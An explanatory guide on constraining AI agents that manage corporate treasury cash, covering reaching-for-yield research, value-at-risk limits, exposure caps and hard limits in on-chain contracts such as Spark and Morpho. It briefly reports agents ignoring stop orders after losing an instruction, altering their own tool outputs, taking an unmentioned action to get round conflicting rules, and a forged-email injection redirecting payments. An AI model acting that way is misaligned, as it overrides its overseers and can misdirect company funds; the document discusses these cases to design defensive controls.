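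In *Reaching for Yield in the Bond Market* (2012), Becker and Ivashina tested whether insurers exploit this. They compared insurers with mutual funds and pension funds, which don't face these capital charges, using quarterly records from 2004 to 2010 of more than four million holdings in 10,045 corporate bonds. Before the financial crisis, insurers held 63% of the three groups' combined holdings in the lowest-yielding quarter of bonds rated AAA to BBB, and 86% in the highest-yielding quarter. Those ratings span two capital charges, so a comparison within one charge is cleaner. For bonds rated AAA to A, which all carry the same charge, Becker and Ivashina reported shares of 72% and 88% in a later summary.

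High yields can also mean that a bond is hard to sell or simply underpriced. After controlling for bond size, maturity and other features, Becker and Ivashina still found that insurers favoured higher-yielding bonds. They found no sign that insurers were especially good at picking bonds. The bonds insurers favoured did not earn higher returns than the bonds they held less of, but their monthly returns varied almost twice as much.

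The ratings did not reflect real differences in risk. Among bonds in the safest capital class, the quarter whose issuers were most expensive to insure against default had a 6% chance of dropping to a lower class within three months, compared with 1% for the cheapest quarter. Insurers that had reached further for yield also did worse in the crisis. An extra 0.18 percentage points of yield on the bonds an insurer held was associated with a further fall of about 15 percentage points in its share price between June 2008 and February 2009. Becker and Ivashina note that these insurers may have taken more risk elsewhere too, so the bonds may not explain the whole difference.

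Insurers with little spare capital reached further for yield, as did listed insurers without large shareholders to monitor management. Accounting rules added to the incentive. If an insurer planned to hold a bond to maturity, its reported income reflected the yield promised at purchase unless the bond defaulted, even if the market price later fell. A company that scores its agent on the advertised yield of the agent's placements would create the same incentive.

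### Money market funds when spreads widened

A manager can also gain room to take risks while the limits stay the same. US rules restricted money market funds to short-term, highly rated debt and capped holdings in any one top-rated issuer at 5% of a fund's assets. Before August 2007, the permitted investments paid at most 25 basis points more than US government debt, so a fund had little to gain from taking risks. Then fears about mortgage losses spread to the banks that issued much of the permitted debt, and the extra yield on the riskier permitted investments rose to as much as 125 basis points.

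Kacperczyk and Schnabl (2013), in *How Safe Are Money Market Funds?*, tracked American prime funds for institutional investors (148 at the start of 2006) using weekly data on yields, holdings and size. Before August 2007, higher yields had no significant effect on deposits. After that, a fund whose yield was one standard deviation (66 basis points) higher attracted extra deposits equal to 0.83% of its assets a week, or about 43% a year. Funds charge a percentage of the money they manage, so this gave them a strong reason to take risks.

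Two funds of about $25 billion each responded differently. The Reserve Primary Fund raised its share of risky assets from zero to 60%, and its yield rose by about 50 basis points relative to the industry average. Fidelity's Institutional Prime fund kept its share steady. Kacperczyk and Schnabl attribute much of the difference to the firms behind the funds. Fidelity had hundreds of other funds whose investors might leave if Institutional Prime failed, while Reserve's manager had almost no other business. Across the industry, firms with more business outside money market funds took less risk in those funds.

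By May 2008 Reserve Primary held $775 million of debt issued by the investment bank Lehman Brothers. This was only about 1% of its assets, but the fund promised to redeem its shares at $1 and could do so only while the assets behind each share were worth at least 99.5 cents. A total loss on the Lehman debt would break that promise. Lehman went bankrupt on 15 September. The next day the fund paid out $10.8 billion, faced requests for another $28 billion and stopped redemptions. Institutional investors withdrew more than $172 billion from money market funds within a week, and the run ended only when the US government guaranteed investments in them.

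A mandate can become dangerous even if nobody changes the agent or its instructions. Under the formula for the agent's lean, if b is 0.1 when the extra yield is 25 basis points, and the agent's undeserved credit rises in proportion to that yield, b reaches 0.5 at 125 basis points and delegation is worth nothing.

Most prime funds reduced their risky holdings after August 2007, and the insurers' preference for riskier bonds disappeared from the second half of that year until the second half of 2009. Becker and Ivashina suggest that the insurers changed their behavior because downgrades had become more likely and investment managers faced closer scrutiny. Wider spreads make reaching for yield more tempting, but whether a manager does it depends on what else the manager stands to lose.

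### Limits on the chance of a loss

Limiting risk directly may not avoid these problems, because a value-at-risk limit can allow an investment with a larger expected loss than one it forbids. Such a limit caps the probability of losing more than a given amount over a given period. Suppose the machinery maker allows at most a 5% chance of losing more than $100,000 in a month. An investment with a 4% chance of losing $2 million is allowed, although its expected loss is $80,000. An investment with a 10% chance of losing $150,000 is forbidden, although its expected loss is only $15,000.

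Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, used a mathematical model, without market data, to work out what a rational investor would do under a limit on the probability of ending below a floor. The investor can trade continuously and wants to get as much satisfaction as possible from final wealth. In good conditions the investor behaves much as if there were no limit. In moderately bad conditions the investor ends exactly at the floor. In the worst conditions, which have exactly the permitted probability, the investor has no protection, because protection against those outcomes is the most expensive and the limit doesn't require it.

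The investor may also gamble when markets fall far enough to put the floor in doubt. It can then be optimal to hold more shares than an investor without a limit would, in the hope of getting back above the floor.

In the cases that Basak and Shapiro calculated, a value-at-risk limit made expected losses in the worst conditions a modest 1% to 10% larger than with no limit. In many of their realistic cases, losses in the worst conditions were two to ten times as large under value-at-risk as under a limit on expected losses, which counts the size of a loss as well as its probability. For an investor with moderate risk aversion, they were almost twice as large with a three-month horizon, a 5% permitted probability and an expected-loss limit of 1% of initial wealth.

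Later models weaken the result but do not eliminate it. *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model* allows prices to jump, and finds that this risk encourages the investor to insure against the worst outcomes as well. Basak and Shapiro had also concluded that investors under such limits make falling markets more volatile. But *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices*, by Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg, found that these investors tend to reduce volatility overall, with some harmful exceptions.

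The simple example may matter more to a treasury than the model. A company with $11.5 million in two funds can't trade continuously or buy protection against every outcome. But an agent that searches hundreds of on-chain markets for the highest yield under a probability limit could easily choose one with a small chance of a near-total loss.

### Agents told to maximise yield

These studies concern human managers and idealised investors, so applying them to language models is an inference. An AI agent earns no fees and doesn't compete for deposits, but if its instructions make headline yield the measure of success, it has the same reason to prefer the riskier of two permitted investments. Unlike Fidelity, it has no other business to restrain it. A language model might still show some restraint, because its training data includes a lot about prudent treasury management and it may interpret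 "maximise yield" as "maximise yield without doing anything reckless". But a treasurer can't know in advance how strong that restraint is or whether it will persist after the next model update.

People should therefore approve each item as though the agent will put as much money into it as the caps allow. If three approved funds pay 4.0%, 4.1% and 4.6%, an agent told to maximise yield may use only the last one. Splitting a broad category into narrower ones helps, as does scoring the agent on yield minus an estimate of expected losses. That estimate should come from outside the agent, or the agent can make a risky fund look attractive by underestimating its risk.

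The company can also measure the lean before handing over any money. The treasurer could give the agent the information available on each of 60 past days, without telling it which allocations experienced staff consider right, and compare its proposals with theirs. The average difference estimates b, and the variation around that average indicates how erratic the agent is. Repeating the test with different wordings of the mandate would show how much of the lean comes from the instructions.

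The treasurer should then raise the riskier fund's yield by 25, 50 and 100 basis points in the test data, each time adding evidence that the fund's risk has risen enough to offset the extra yield. An agent that weighs risk properly will leave its allocation roughly unchanged. A test that uses only quiet months could miss an agent that chases yield, because Reserve Primary and Fidelity's fund had almost the same yields before August 2007.

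## Turning a treasury policy into numerical limits

An agent needs other limits besides a cap on the riskier fund. Many companies already have most of them in a written investment policy, but the people who wrote it expected a treasurer to interpret it. Before software can check compliance with a rule in that policy, someone has to decide what to measure, which data to use, what threshold to apply and when to check.

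A numerical limit may still need interpretation before an agent can apply it. a16z crypto's *Investment Policy* (2022), a fill-in template from a venture capital firm, limits each issuer to 5% of the portfolio or $1 million, whichever is greater. The limit is therefore $2.5 million for a $50 million portfolio and $1 million, or 10%, for a $10 million portfolio. The template values each holding at cost and the whole portfolio at market prices, counts a parent company and its subsidiaries as one issuer, and exempts US government debt. A programmer can turn all of this into code. But the template doesn't exempt money market funds, so software that applied the limit literally would let the company with the larger portfolio put only $2.5 million in each fund. A treasurer would probably assume that a fund with hundreds of holdings doesn't count as a single issuer. Someone has to decide whether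 it does before the agent starts work. Otherwise the agent will decide, perhaps differently from one day to the next.

### The largest possible loss

A company should base its exposure caps on the loss it can bear. Bank regulators set limits this way. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Large exposures* standard limits an international bank's exposure to any one counterparty to 25% of its core capital, so that the counterparty's sudden failure can't endanger the bank's survival.

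A company can work out its own worst case from its caps. Let c be the cap on a holding in dollars, and s the share of that holding the company would lose if it failed. The agent can't hold more than c, and a failure can't take more than s of what it holds, so with n holdings:

Maximum loss ≤ c₁s₁ + c₂s₂ + … + cₙsₙ

This loss bound assumes the agent fills every cap and everything fails on the same day, so it doesn't require estimating how likely each failure is or whether failures tend to coincide. This is its main advantage over a value-at-risk limit.

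Suppose a company has $50 million and will tolerate a loss of $2 million. Its draft policy allows up to 20% in on-chain lending and keeps the rest in government money market funds, whose possible loss the company treats as zero. A bug in a lending contract could wipe out everything deposited in it, so the draft puts $10 million at risk, five times the tolerated loss. To stay within its tolerance, the company must lower the lending limit to 4%, or $2 million.

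Any other risky holding counts against the same $2 million allowance. If the company also keeps up to $2.5 million in uninsured deposits at one bank, and assumes it would lose 40% of them if the bank failed, the deposits use $1 million of it. The on-chain limit then falls to 2%.

The 4% cap makes a failure bearable, but the investment may still be a bad one. If on-chain lending pays 3 percentage points more than the government fund, $2 million earns an extra $60,000 a year, and a single total failure would cancel 33 years of that gain. Let p be the yearly chance of total failure and r the government fund's yield. The two investments have the same expected value when (1 − p)(1 + r + 0.03) = 1 + r, which gives p = 0.03/(1.03 + r). If r is 4%, a 2.8% yearly chance of failure cancels the expected gain. A clean record is weak evidence that the true rate is lower, because a market with a 3% yearly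 chance of failure has an 86% chance of surviving its first five years.

The bound also covers only one round of losses. If the on-chain market fails and the agent is allowed to invest another 4% of the remaining $48 million there, a second failure brings the total loss to $3.92 million. The company should subtract each loss from the agent's allowance until a person resets it.

A 4% cap and a $2 million cap are equal only when the company holds $50 million in cash. If its cash grows to $80 million, the 4% cap allows a $3.2 million holding, and if its cash shrinks to $25 million, the $2 million cap allows a holding worth 8% of the total. The company can avoid both problems by setting the cap at the lower of 4% and $2 million.

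A holding can exceed its cap without the agent doing anything. Morpho, a provider of on-chain lending markets and vaults, checks percentage caps only when money goes into a market, so a market's share can rise above its cap when depositors withdraw from the rest of the vault. a16z crypto's template also tests each holding only at purchase. The Basel limit applies at all times, and a bank that breaches it must tell its supervisor immediately and correct the breach quickly. An agent's limits should work more like the Basel limit, since software can easily repeat the test every day. A breach should at least block further purchases.

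### When several venues share one weakness

A company that caps its positions in five on-chain markets at $2 million each could lose up to $10 million without exceeding any cap. This could happen if all five markets use the same oracle, because one wrong price could let borrowers drain them all on the same afternoon. A treasurer may find that scenario too pessimistic and assume that only one market will fail at a time, which would put the possible loss at only $2 million.

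Vault curator Gauntlet's documentation, *Risk Parameterization & Controls*, describes a weakness in Morpho's first generation of vaults. A curator with five markets that relied on one oracle had to cap each market separately and add up the combined exposure outside the blockchain. The second generation lets the curator set one cap on everything that depends on a given oracle, collateral asset or lending protocol, and the contract enforces it. Morpho's *Liquidity Curation* gives the examples of a cap of 20 million USDC (a dollar stablecoin) on markets that accept a bitcoin-backed token as collateral and a cap of 30% of the vault in any one protocol.

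The $50 million company could use such caps to divide its $2 million among three markets. Markets A and B use the same oracle, and B and C accept the same collateral. The company caps each market at $800,000, A and B together at $1.2 million, and B and C together at $1.2 million.

| Market | Most the agent can place when using the full $2 million | Counts towards the oracle cap | Counts towards the collateral cap |
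|---|---|---|---|
| A | $800,000 | $800,000 | – |
| B | $400,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| C | $800,000 | – | $800,000 |
| Total | $2,000,000 | $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 |

The shared caps limit the loss from a failure of either the oracle or the collateral to at most $1.2 million. Without them, the agent could put $800,000 each in A and B and lose $1.6 million if the oracle failed. The $2 million total is also a shared cap, because all three markets depend on the same blockchain and perhaps the same stablecoin. It also limits losses from shared weaknesses that nobody has noticed.

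Ordinary investments also have hidden links. Under the Basel standard, a bank must treat two companies as one if one controls the other, or if one's financial trouble would probably spread to the other. It must also look through funds to what they own. A company with $2 million on deposit at a bank and $10 million in a prime fund that holds 5% of its assets in the same bank's debt has $2.5 million at risk at that bank. If a bank has invested more than 0.25% of its core capital in a fund whose holdings it can't identify, it must count that investment and all its other unidentified ones as a single "unknown client". A company can copy this rule for an agent by putting every market whose oracle or collateral it can't identify under one small cap, so that missing data reduces what the agent can do.

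### The other limits

An exposure cap works alongside several other limits, each of which needs its own data and an owner to set it. The data should come from a source the agent can't alter, and the owner's results shouldn't improve when the limit is loosened. The examples here are for the $50 million company.

| Limit | Example | Data needed | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted instruments | Four named government money market funds and three named on-chain markets | Exact fund codes and contract addresses | Board, on the treasurer's proposal |
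| Exposure caps | On-chain lending: the lower of $2 million and 4% | All balances, and each holding's issuer, venue, oracle and collateral | Chief financial officer |
| Maturity limit | No money tied up for more than 90 days | The date when each holding turns back into cash | Chief financial officer |
| Liquidity floor | $20 million available the same day | Balances, payment calendar and fund cut-off times | Treasurer, with the chief financial officer's approval |
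| Leverage | No borrowing | Debts to banks and on-chain lenders | Board |
| Loss trigger | No new investments after a $500,000 loss | Independent prices | Chief financial officer |
| Approved payees | Named bank accounts and wallet addresses only | Details that staff have confirmed with the payee | Staff who keep supplier records and can't start payments |
| Expiry date | Permissions end after 90 days unless someone renews them | Date of the last approval | Whoever granted the permission |

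**Permitted instruments** are the first control in many public-sector policies. The US Government Finance Officers Association's *Sample Investment Policy* limits credit risk partly by restricting investments to listed security types. Software needs a narrower list, because a category such as "money market funds" could include a fund that nobody at the company has examined. The list should also name the permitted actions, since a contract that accepts deposits may also make loans.

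An empty list of permitted instruments should permit nothing. On the crypto exchange Pacifica, leaving this list blank allows a vault's manager to trade every instrument on the exchange, according to Pacifica's *Risk Controls*. That may suit a trading vault, but if a treasury used the same rule, a configuration file that failed to load could remove the limit entirely.

**Maturity limits** can fail to ensure that cash is available for bills. a16z crypto's template limits each security to 24 months remaining and the portfolio's weighted average to 13 months. For a bond whose interest rate resets periodically, however, the template uses the next reset date as the maturity, so a ten-year bond that resets every three months would count as a three-month investment. This makes sense for interest-rate risk, because the bond's price barely moves when rates change, but the issuer may not repay for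 ten years. An agent seeking yield could fill the portfolio with such bonds. If the limit is meant to keep cash available for bills, the check should use the repayment date, or the notice period for a deposit. On-chain lending usually has no repayment date, so the check has to use the cash available for withdrawal at that moment.

The **liquidity floor** should start from expected payments. *Ethereum Foundation Treasury Policy* (Wang, 2025) describes how the foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, sizes a larger, slower-moving reserve. The foundation multiplies annual spending, currently 15% of the treasury, by 2.5 years, so a $100 million treasury would hold $37.5 million in assets denominated in ordinary currencies and $62.5 million in ether. If the price of ether halved, the treasury would be worth $68.75 million and the formula would give a reserve of only $25.8 million. An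 agent that applied the formula literally would treat $11.7 million as spare, although staff and suppliers would still cost $15 million a year. The foundation's board and management review both inputs regularly and could correct this, but an agent's floor should use spending in dollars from the start.

**Leverage** needs a numerical limit, even if that limit is zero. Wang's policy allows the foundation to borrow stablecoins to seek higher yields but sets no maximum. The check must add up debts across all accounts, because an agent could borrow in one market and deposit the proceeds in another while staying within the deposit cap in each.

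**Loss triggers** come from trading. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) lists stop-loss limits and controls on cumulative losses among the usual ways of managing risk. A stop-loss sells a holding once its price has fallen by a set amount. For a treasury, stopping new investments and calling a person is usually safer, since a forced sale can turn a brief price error into a real loss. Loss triggers cannot replace a cap, because a faulty contract can lose the whole $2 million before the first alarm.

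**Approved payees** limit losses from payments to thieves, which the bound leaves out because that money is no longer in any holding. Staff who confirm a change to a payee's bank details should use contact information they already had rather than rely on the message that asked for the change.

**Expiry dates** on an agent's permissions guard against missed reviews. a16z crypto's template calls for an annual review, but the old limits stay in force if nobody does it. When an agent's permission expires, it should stop making new investments but keep existing ones, and a person should take over any payments that are due.

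### Words without numbers

Some policy language can't be turned into a numerical check. The Illinois State Treasurer's *Sample Investment Policy* describes the "prudent person" rule as the standard of care for those who invest public funds. The rule concerns how people act, including what they looked into before deciding, so no property of a portfolio can prove that they followed it. Telling an agent to "invest prudently" sets only a vague limit. The duty of prudence should stay with the people who choose the instruments and caps.

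"Investment grade" conventionally means a rating of BBB− or better, but rating agencies can disagree about the same bond. a16z crypto's template requires a long-term rating of at least A− from one agency, whereas the City of Tampa's *Authorized Investment & Portfolio Composition* requires corporate notes to have ratings in the A category from two. A note rated A− by one agency and BBB+ by another meets the template's requirement but not Tampa's. Under the one-agency rule, an AI agent can seek higher yields by choosing bonds that a single agency has rated generously, much as the insurers in Becker and Ivashina's study favoured the riskier bonds within a capital class. Using the lowest available rating and rejecting unrated bonds would prevent this.

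Under its policy, the Ethereum Foundation also favours "battle-tested" protocols and aims to keep its deposits to a "modest portion" of any project's total. "Modest portion" is easy to convert to a maximum of, say, 2% of the project's deposits. "Battle-tested" is harder to convert. Someone could define it as two years of operation with at least $500 million in deposits and no change to the code, but a contract can meet all three conditions and still contain a serious bug. It is better for a person to judge whether a protocol is battle-tested once, when deciding whether to add it to the approved list, and for software to check only the list. The numerical conditions can still help to screen candidates.

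### Conflicting rules and no permitted action

When one rule allows an action and another forbids it, the prohibition should take precedence. Pacifica applies this principle to its lists, so an instrument on both the permitted and blocked lists is blocked. The principle doesn't help when every option, including doing nothing, breaks a rule.

Suppose the $50 million company caps each of its four government funds at 20% and on-chain lending at 4%. These caps add up to 84%, so if the agent has filled them all, the remaining $8 million has to stay in the bank. If the bank's cap is $2.5 million, that is a breach too, even though no single limit is wrong. Software can catch this in advance by checking that all the caps add up to at least the company's total cash, and it should repeat the check with the largest balance in the forecast.

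The policy also needs a ranking of objectives for the cases that such a check misses. a16z crypto's template puts preserving principal first, having enough cash second and return last. The company could add a named fallback, such as leaving excess cash in the main bank account for up to one business day while the agent alerts the treasurer. The agent should report which rules conflict and what it proposes, then wait. It shouldn't look for a similar action that the policy doesn't mention, as the agent did in Callway and Grevy's overnight credit line case.

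A breach doesn't always require an immediate sale. Under a16z crypto's template, if a rating agency downgrades a bond, the investment manager has two business days to report it and recommend what to do. The manager may hold the bond in the meantime unless the company orders a sale. An agent could send the report within minutes, but a person should decide whether to sell at a price that may already reflect the downgrade.

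### Who may change a limit

Loosening a limit should take longer and need more people's approval than tightening one, because wrongly loosening it can lose far more money. If the $50 million company cuts its on-chain cap from 4% to zero without good reason, it loses about $164 a day in extra interest, whereas wrongly raising the cap to 20% puts another $8 million at risk.

A reasonable rule would let the treasurer or the chief financial officer tighten any limit immediately and alone. Loosening a limit would require approval from its owner and a second person outside the treasury team, followed by a wait of perhaps five working days in which either approver or an internal auditor could cancel the change. The University of Strathclyde's *Treasury Management Policy* already includes part of this arrangement, under which the chief financial officer should lower limits or suspend dealings when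 a counterparty's credit rating may be impaired, while a committee reviews the limits once a year.

On-chain vaults can build the delay into the contract. Morpho lets curators lower a cap at once but delays increases by a set period of zero to three weeks. The delay is meant to let depositors withdraw before a change takes effect, according to Morpho's *Risk & Security Documentation*. Depositors can't do this if the delay is set to zero, so an organisation should check the setting before it deposits. Gauntlet notes that a curator can shorten the delay only after waiting out the current one, which stops a thief with the curator's key from removing the delay and raising the caps on the same day.

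Morpho's *Emergency Procedures (Vaults V2)* tells staff to cancel any pending cap increases before cutting a market's cap to zero, since an increase left in the queue could later reopen the market. A zero cap only stops new money from going in, so someone must still withdraw what is already there. If the vault automatically sends new deposits to that market, those deposits may fail until someone redirects them.

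A change loosens a limit if it gives the agent more room. Lowering the liquidity floor, adding a payee and postponing an expiry date all do this, so each should require the slower procedure. Changes to the assumptions behind a cap should require it too. If someone cuts the assumed loss on a failed on-chain market from 100% to 50%, the cap allowed under the loss bound rises from $2 million to $4 million, although the market is as risky as before.

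## Where the limits are enforced

A slow procedure for loosening a limit is useless if the agent can send money by a route that never checks the limit. A transfer passes through several systems on its way out, and they differ in how much information they have and how easily the agent can bypass them.

### The path of one transfer

Suppose a fraudster emails the $50 million company, posing as one of its approved government funds, and gives a new bank account for deposits. The agent treats the email as genuine and decides to send $3 million there.

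The agent's prompt includes an instruction to pay only accounts in the company's payee file, and a good model will usually follow it. But a forged email also reaches the model as text, and the model's output determines whether the agent follows the instruction or the email.

If the agent goes ahead, its order should reach a validator, an ordinary program that compares each proposed order with the limits. The validator, which never reads the email, looks up the account number in the payee file, doesn't find it and rejects the order.

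An order that passes the earlier checks goes to the treasury system or, on-chain, to the wallet, and either can require a second person's approval. The bank or smart contract is the final check, and it can reject a payment to an unregistered payee even if every check inside the company has failed.

| Place | What it can check | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Anything the model understands | A persuasive message, or an instruction that drops out of the model's memory |
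| Validator | Payees, caps and the liquidity floor across all accounts | An agent that can edit the validator's data or send orders by another route |
| Treasury system or wallet | The user's permissions, the amount and the approvals | A shared login, or an approver who sees a false description |
| Bank or smart contract | Registered payees, account limits and permitted functions | A badly set limit or faulty code |

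Later checks, by the bank or smart contract, are harder to bypass but use less information. A bank can't enforce a $20 million liquidity floor that covers accounts at three banks, because it sees only the accounts it holds. The validator therefore has to apply most of the investment policy, while the bank or contract should repeat the few limits that stop money from going to unapproved recipients.

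A validator can check only what reaches it as data. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, wrote automatic checks for agents' rules and ran them on records from three sets of test tasks. When outsiders had tricked the agent into actions such as sending money to the wrong account, the checks caught 92–94% of the successful attacks. In customer-service tasks, where many rules depended on what the customer had agreed to in conversation, they caught violations in 16–19% of the runs that contained any. That rose to 58–63% when the agents had to record details such as the customer's permission in a structured form. These checks ran afterwards, but a validator that runs before payment has the same limitation. A treasurer's approval should reach it as a record that names the payee, amount and date, because a chat message such as "yes,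 go ahead" may not show which payment was approved.

### Limits the agent can rewrite

Instructions in a prompt can also disappear. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta's AI laboratory, asked an agent to suggest emails to archive or delete, but to take no action until she told it to. Her inbox was too large for the model's working memory, so the software condensed the earlier conversation and dropped her instruction to wait. The agent began clearing the inbox and continued while she typed orders to stop, as the software developer Simon Willison recounted on his blog. An agent told to ask before moving more than $1 million could lose that instruction in the same way after processing many bank messages.

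Moving the limit from the prompt to a settings file doesn't help if the agent can edit the file. It could change a $2 million cap to $20 million while trying to clear an error message, and the validator would then approve a $20 million order. The same problem arises if the agent can edit the payee file or the balances that the validator reads. An agent that has the bank password can bypass the validator.

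Agents sometimes tamper with records. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, into OpenAI agents that attacked the Hugging Face software platform. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators reviewed, agents had altered the output of their own tools. Hacking is very different from cash management, but a company shouldn't assume that an agent will never touch a file it has permission to change.

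A practical way to test a limit is to give a staff member every login and tool the agent has and ask them to send a forbidden payment to a test account. If the payment goes through without approval from another person or system, the limit is soft.

A rule can be impossible to rewrite without being a hard limit. In the scheme that Hua and colleagues propose, the company providing the agent records a digital fingerprint of each rule on a blockchain, so that nobody can quietly change the rule later. But a verifier checks for violations and pays the user from a deposit only after the user complains, by which time the forbidden transfer has already gone through.

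### Repairing a proposal instead of rejecting it

A validator that finds a violation can reject the order, which leaves the money where it is, or repair the order by changing it to the nearest permitted allocation. Suppose no fund may hold more than 50%, and the agent proposes 70% in fund A, 20% in B and 10% in C. "Nearest" usually means the permitted allocation with the smallest sum of squared changes from the proposal. Fund A has to lose 20 points. Giving them all to B would add 20² = 400 to the sum, while giving 10 each to B and C adds only 10² + 10² = 200. The repaired allocation is therefore 50/30/20.

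*BiasMix-Finance* (Kukreja, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on three fairly small models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 nano and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model had to divide a portfolio among 16 exchange-traded funds. The scenarios set limits on volatility, fees, concentration and the share in any one fund or sector, and nudged the model towards a common mistake, such as investing too heavily in gold or technology shares.

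Of the 189 first proposals in the final test, 67% broke at least one limit. The share was 81% when the model simply answered, 67% when it first criticised its own draft, and 54% when software picked the least offending of five attempts. After repair, none of the 189 broke a limit. Enforcing the limits this way eliminated the violations, which self-criticism and selection had only reduced. Because the nudges were meant to cause violations, these rates don't predict how often a current model would break a treasury's limits.

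The median repair was small, at 0.066 on a scale where the change from 70/20/10 to 50/30/20 measures 0.245, but that median includes the third of proposals that needed no repair. Repair sizes also differed widely between investor profiles. Every proposal for the conservative profile broke a limit, and the typical repair there was between 0.22 and 0.46. One model put the entire conservative portfolio into a broad US bond fund. That profile's concentration limit requires at least nine funds, so the repaired portfolio had little in common with the model's proposal.

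Repair can also do harm. In the 70/20/10 example, it doubles the holding in fund C, which the agent may have kept at 10% because it had read bad news about the fund. The repair software doesn't take that news into account. Kukreja and colleagues tested only whether the portfolios stayed within the limits, not their returns or trading costs, so their results can't show whether the repaired portfolios were good investments.

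A treasurer who sees only the final allocations may also not realise that the agent is failing, because every allocation complies with the limits. If a forged message persuades the agent to put everything into one bad fund, repair cuts the allocation from 100% to the 50% cap, which looks like an ordinary decision. Kukreja and colleagues suggest logging the draft, the violations and the size of each repair. A company could go further and repair only overshoots of a percentage point or two, which are probably rounding errors, and reject the rest. It should never repair payments, because replacing a fraudster with the nearest permitted payee would send the money to an unrelated supplier.

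### Spark: limits built for a hijacked account

The Spark Liquidity Layer is one of the clearest examples of hard limits on automated allocation. Spark is an on-chain lending and savings project governed through Sky, the organisation formerly called MakerDAO. The system moves stablecoins among lending markets, vaults and exchanges on several blockchains. One contract holds all the funds, a second contains the permitted actions, and a third keeps track of the rate limits. Spark defines four roles:

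- The **admin**, run by governance vote, appoints the others and sets the limits. The design trusts it completely.
- The **relayer** is the account through which Spark's planning software gives instructions. It can call only the permitted actions.
- The **freezer** can halt the relayer in an emergency.
- The **controller** is the contract that carries out permitted actions and updates the rate limits.

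Spark tells its auditors to assume that an attacker has taken full control of the relayer. Even then, the contracts must keep the money inside the system and hold losses to a reasonable level. Spark doesn't describe the planning software as a language model, but the design would suit one well, because the same limits apply whether a bad instruction comes from a forged email, a stolen key or a model's arithmetic mistake. Either of two keys can operate the relayer's wallet, which would be reckless if the wallet could send money anywhere.

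Each action and venue has its own rate limit. If governance hasn't set one, Spark's contract treats the allowance as zero and the transaction fails, so forgetting a venue blocks it. The formula for the allowance available at any moment is:

allowance = min(slope × time since last update + amount left at last update, maximum)

The slope is the refill rate. The formula also gives a bound on how much can move over a longer period. Call the maximum M, the slope s and the length of the period T. The allowance is at most M at the start, the refill adds at most s × T, and every dollar moved uses up a dollar of allowance. Therefore:

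Amount moved ≤ M + s × T

If reversing an action restores some of its allowance, the bound applies to the net amount.

In January, Spark (2026) asked its token holders to approve a limit on one set of swaps, with a maximum of 5 million that refills at 50 million a day. If each swapped token is worth a dollar, a hijacked relayer could swap $5 million at once, up to $7.1 million in the first hour and up to $55 million in the first day. Freezing the relayer after ten minutes would hold the total to about $5.3 million.

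These figures are the amounts moved, and the loss should be much smaller. A swap loses money through slippage, the gap between the expected price and the price received. If the contract rejects any swap that loses more than 0.5%, the $55 million of swaps can lose at most $275,000. A deposit may lose nothing in a sound lending market but everything in a failing one, so for deposits the choice of permitted venues matters more than the rate limit.

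Limits like these restrict ordinary business, which creates pressure to raise them. In July 2025, Sky (2025) polled its members on doubling both parts of the limit for one vault, which would raise the maximum daily transfer from 75 million to 150 million. That November, Spark (2025) proposed raising the rate at which the limit on deposits of the stablecoin USDT into its own lending market refills, from 100 million to 200 million a day, so that the limit wouldn't leave money idle. Withdrawals from that market already had no limit, which is sensible if the money goes back to the main contract.

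Separate limits also don't cap the total. ChainSecurity's *Code Assessment of the Permissionless SLL Withdrawals Smart Contracts* (2026) audits a new contract that would let depositors in Spark's savings vaults withdraw when the planning software is down. Each vault has its own rate limit, but all of them draw on the same pool of money, so together they can take the sum of their limits. The auditors found that the live limits on transfers to all four vaults were set to unlimited. That was less dangerous while only the relayer could start these transfers, but the new contract would let any depositor start them. Spark was expected to set finite limits before launching it.

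### When the limit itself is faulty

A hard limit enforces what its code checks, which may differ from the intended policy. Another project, Grove, uses a modified copy of Spark's controller. ChainSecurity's *Code Assessment of the Grove ALM Controller Smart Contracts* (2025) lists 16 findings, including one of high severity and none that were critical.

The most serious flaw was a slippage limit that didn't work. Suppose the policy allows a 1% loss, and the relayer sells $1 million of tokens in a market where an attacker has distorted the price, receiving only $600,000. The relayer had to state the lowest proceeds it would accept, but the contract checked only that this minimum was at least 99% of the actual proceeds, rather than of the tokens' $1 million value. A minimum of $595,000 would therefore pass, since 99% of $600,000 is $594,000.

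Another fault allowed the relayer to name one market and add money to a position in another. The deposit reduced the first market's allowance, and the second market's limit was never applied.

Grove's developers fixed both faults. Swaps must now stay close to an average of recent prices, which is harder to distort. The developers chose not to add the same protection to withdrawals from these markets because they judged that a need to exit quickly in a crisis was more likely than a hijacked relayer exploiting the gap.

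In both faults, the relayer supplied a number or a name that the check relied on. A company's validator could easily have the same weakness. If the agent labels its own orders, it can label a bond fund as a money market fund, and the order will count against the wrong cap. The validator should look up the category from the fund's code, and someone should regularly submit orders that ought to fail to check that the validator rejects them.

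### Morpho's roles and kpk's fixed-rule agents

Morpho's second-generation vaults are also built on the assumption that someone may steal the account that gives daily instructions. Morpho's *Roles & Capabilities* sets out four roles. The owner appoints the curator but can't move the assets directly. The curator sets the caps, and the allocator, which may be a bot with its key permanently online, works within them. The sentinel can only reduce risk, by pulling money out of a market, lowering a cap or cancelling a change that the curator has proposed.

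Morpho recommends protecting each role in proportion to the damage it could do. It suggests, for example, that the owner's wallet require four out of six signatures, and the curator's two out of four or three out of five. A single key can be enough for the allocator, because anyone who stole it could only misallocate money among approved markets.

The thief could still do harm by filling the riskiest approved market up to its cap, or by moving cash into a market from which withdrawals are slow. Morpho's caps limit how much money can be in one market, whereas Spark's rate limits control how fast it gets there. A treasury should use both, because a bad allocator limited only by caps can do all the damage they allow in a few minutes, while one limited only by a rate limit needs longer but may end up placing far more.

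The asset manager kpk advertised a "multi-agent automation system" when it introduced its vaults on Morpho. The agents follow fixed rules and "are not AI systems", according to *Curation as an Infrastructure Layer*, a DL News report on kpk's methods. One agent moves money among approved markets in normal conditions, and the other withdraws it from a market when warning signs cross set thresholds. Permissions written into a contract restrict each agent to particular functions, ranges of values and rates. A separate council must approve any change to those permissions.

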